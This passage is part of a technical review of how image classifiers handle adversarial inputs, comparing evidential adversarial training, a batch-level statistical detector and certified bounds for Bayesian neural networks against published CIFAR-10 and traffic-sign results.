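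These figures are for a classifier that always answers. The losses suggest that its remaining mistakes would be hard to detect. For the mixture, the mean loss under the attack on accuracy was 2.88 nats, much lower than the undefended network's 16.3. But if the correct predictions, which are 70% of the total, contribute little to that loss, the wrong ones average nearly 10 nats, so when the model is wrong it typically gives the right digit a probability below 0.01%.

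Arce and colleagues did attack the uncertainty. They mixed digits with pictures of clothing, raised the entropy of the digits and lowered that of the clothing, and discarded the half of the images with the highest entropy. The mixture and the learned attacker did better than working backwards at every attack strength. But the attack on digits pushed the entropy up, whereas the one in Feng and colleagues' benchmark pushes it down to hide an error. This also explains why the attack in the last column does less damage than the one before it, since its second half partly undoes the confident errors of the first.

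### Keeping the evidence stable

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) found that adversarial training can make a model less likely to misclassify adversarial inputs but worse at detecting when it has misclassified one. They propose evidential adversarial training to improve both.

An evidential network doesn't average over parameter settings. It outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_c$ for each class and sets

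$$\alpha_c = e_c + 1, \qquad \hat{p}_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_k \alpha_k}$$

The numbers $\alpha_c$ define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over class probabilities. With ten classes and no evidence, each class has an expected probability of 0.10. Five units of evidence for one class raise its expected probability to 0.40, and 90 units raise it to 0.91. During training, an attack searches for the permitted input change that most shifts the logarithms of the $\alpha_c$, and the loss penalises this shift. This trains the network to keep both its label and its amount of evidence steady.

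The main tests used CIFAR-10 and AutoAttack, a standard combination of strong attacks, with changes of up to 8/255. Sournac and colleagues measure selective prediction by the share of all images that the classifier both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over every possible rejection rate, so lower is better. With an error rate of *e*, even a perfect ordering of the images cannot score below *e*²/2, because once the classifier has accepted every image it gets right, any others it accepts are wrong. The table adds this minimum, calculated from the reported accuracies.

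| Training method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Accepted errors, attacked | Minimum at that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 51.6% | 12.3% | 11.7% |
| TRADES-AWP | 84.9% | 55.9% | 11.3% | 9.7% |
| IKL-AT | 85.0% | 56.2% | 11.3% | 9.6% |
| Evidential | 88.2% | 55.4% | 10.7% | 10.0% |

TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT are later variants of adversarial training that penalise differences between the predictions for clean and altered images. They make fewer errors under attack than plain adversarial training, but they are about 1.6 points from their minimum, compared with 0.6 for plain adversarial training. The evidential method is about 0.7 points from its minimum. It seems to order its errors roughly as well as plain adversarial training, and it makes fewer of them.

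Even so, 55% accuracy under attack is low, and all four methods give up clean accuracy to reach it, falling well below the roughly 95% that normal training can reach on this dataset. In another set of runs, three earlier methods, including TRADES-AWP and IKL-AT, could accept only 18% to 26% of the attacked images at a risk of 5%. A perfect ordering of the images would have let them accept about half.

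AutoAttack targets the label, so these tests weren't adaptive either. The attack used in training does target the evidence, so there is reason to expect some resistance, but Sournac and colleagues don't report a test attack that searches for a wrong label with low entropy. The evidential output offered no protection by itself, since removing the penalty on shifting evidence reduced the mean accuracy over clean and attacked images from 71.5% to 20.1%.

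### Testing a batch of inputs

A defender who can wait for several inputs can also test them together. *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* (2017) reported that a statistical test could recognise sets of 10 to 100 inputs that contained adversarial ones. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *USAD*, build uncertainty into a test of this kind. They measure how widely the network's internal features spread across a batch of new inputs and how much adding random noise to each image changes its features, then compare both measurements with those from a reference set of clean inputs.

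To set the threshold, the method pools the two sets, reshuffles them many times and recomputes the difference each time. If the batch is clean, the original difference follows the same distribution as the reshuffled ones, so a threshold that only 5% of the shuffles exceed gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the attack. The classifier stays the same, so it loses no accuracy on clean data.

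On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 4/255, the test flagged practically every batch of ten attacked images. Zhou and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack, which tries to fool the classifier and to shrink the test's own measure of difference:

| Images in the batch | Batches flagged, ordinary attack | Batches flagged, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 81.8% |
| 20 | 100% | 99.8% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

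This is the most direct test of a detector among these four studies, and the method does well. The feature spread alone would not have been enough, because its detection rate on batches of ten fell from 100% to 18.6% once the attacker targeted it.

The method works well only when attacks are common. It flagged 90% of 50-image batches containing 20 attacked images, but only 35% of those containing ten. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, 10,000 inputs make 200 batches, and only one of them contains an attacked image, along with 49 clean ones. The test would probably flag that batch little more often than a clean one, while the 199 clean batches would cause up to ten false alarms on average, each covering 50 images. Harmless changes in the data, such as those from a new camera, can also trigger the test, because it checks for any difference in these features.

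### Whether this is still the original idea

These results give little support to the original hope that a posterior fitted only to ordinary data would give high uncertainty on adversarial inputs. Deng and colleagues' variational posterior was nearly useless against the single-step attack until they trained it on noisy images. The evidential network and the batch test have no posterior over parameters.

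Arce and colleagues' defence is a harder case because it uses a posterior in the full sense, with the attacker as part of the model. Including the attacker assumes what the posterior might have been expected to discover, but every posterior depends on assumptions that the data don't supply. Even the prior that worked so well on the spheres came from knowing the answer. The assumption that small changes leave a label intact is a claim about ordinary images, much like the assumption that rotations do. The size and kind of change still have to be specified, and the training gives no particular reason to expect uncertainty about attacks of another kind. The learned attacker loosens this requirement a little, because nobody has to specify its strategy in advance.

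### Certified bounds

A certificate shows that no attack within a given size of change can succeed on a given input, which a failed attack cannot show. *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) gave certified lower bounds on the probability that a network drawn from the posterior is safe throughout a region of inputs. *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Patane and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to the averaged prediction and added upper bounds.

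The method works with ranges instead of single numbers. If a weight lies between 1.9 and 2.1 and an input between 0.9 and 1.1, their product lies between 1.71 and 2.31. Carrying such ranges through all the layers gives limits on the output for every permitted change to the image and every network whose weights fall within a given set of ranges, called a "box". Averaging these limits over many boxes, each weighted by its posterior probability, bounds the final prediction.

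Wicker and colleagues applied this to a network that tells speed-limit signs from warning signs. For one speed-limit sign, the probability of the right class stayed above 0.81 for every change of up to 2/255 per pixel. For a meaningless sign, neither class's probability could reach 0.75 within the same limit, so they certified that the network remains unsure. This second result gives a detector a guarantee that no adaptive attack within the limit can break.

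The limit is small, though. It is a quarter of the 8/255 that Feng and colleagues allowed on CIFAR-10, and the problem has only two classes. The network also needed adversarial training to get useful certificates. Its size suggests why larger networks are difficult to certify. It has 471,000 parameters, and if their posteriors were independent Gaussians, a single box would have to extend about 4.8 standard deviations to either side in every parameter to hold half of the posterior. Ranges that wide quickly make the bounds on the output useless. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) offers provably tighter lower bounds on the probability that a sampled network is safe, by searching for safe weights more efficiently than random sampling does.
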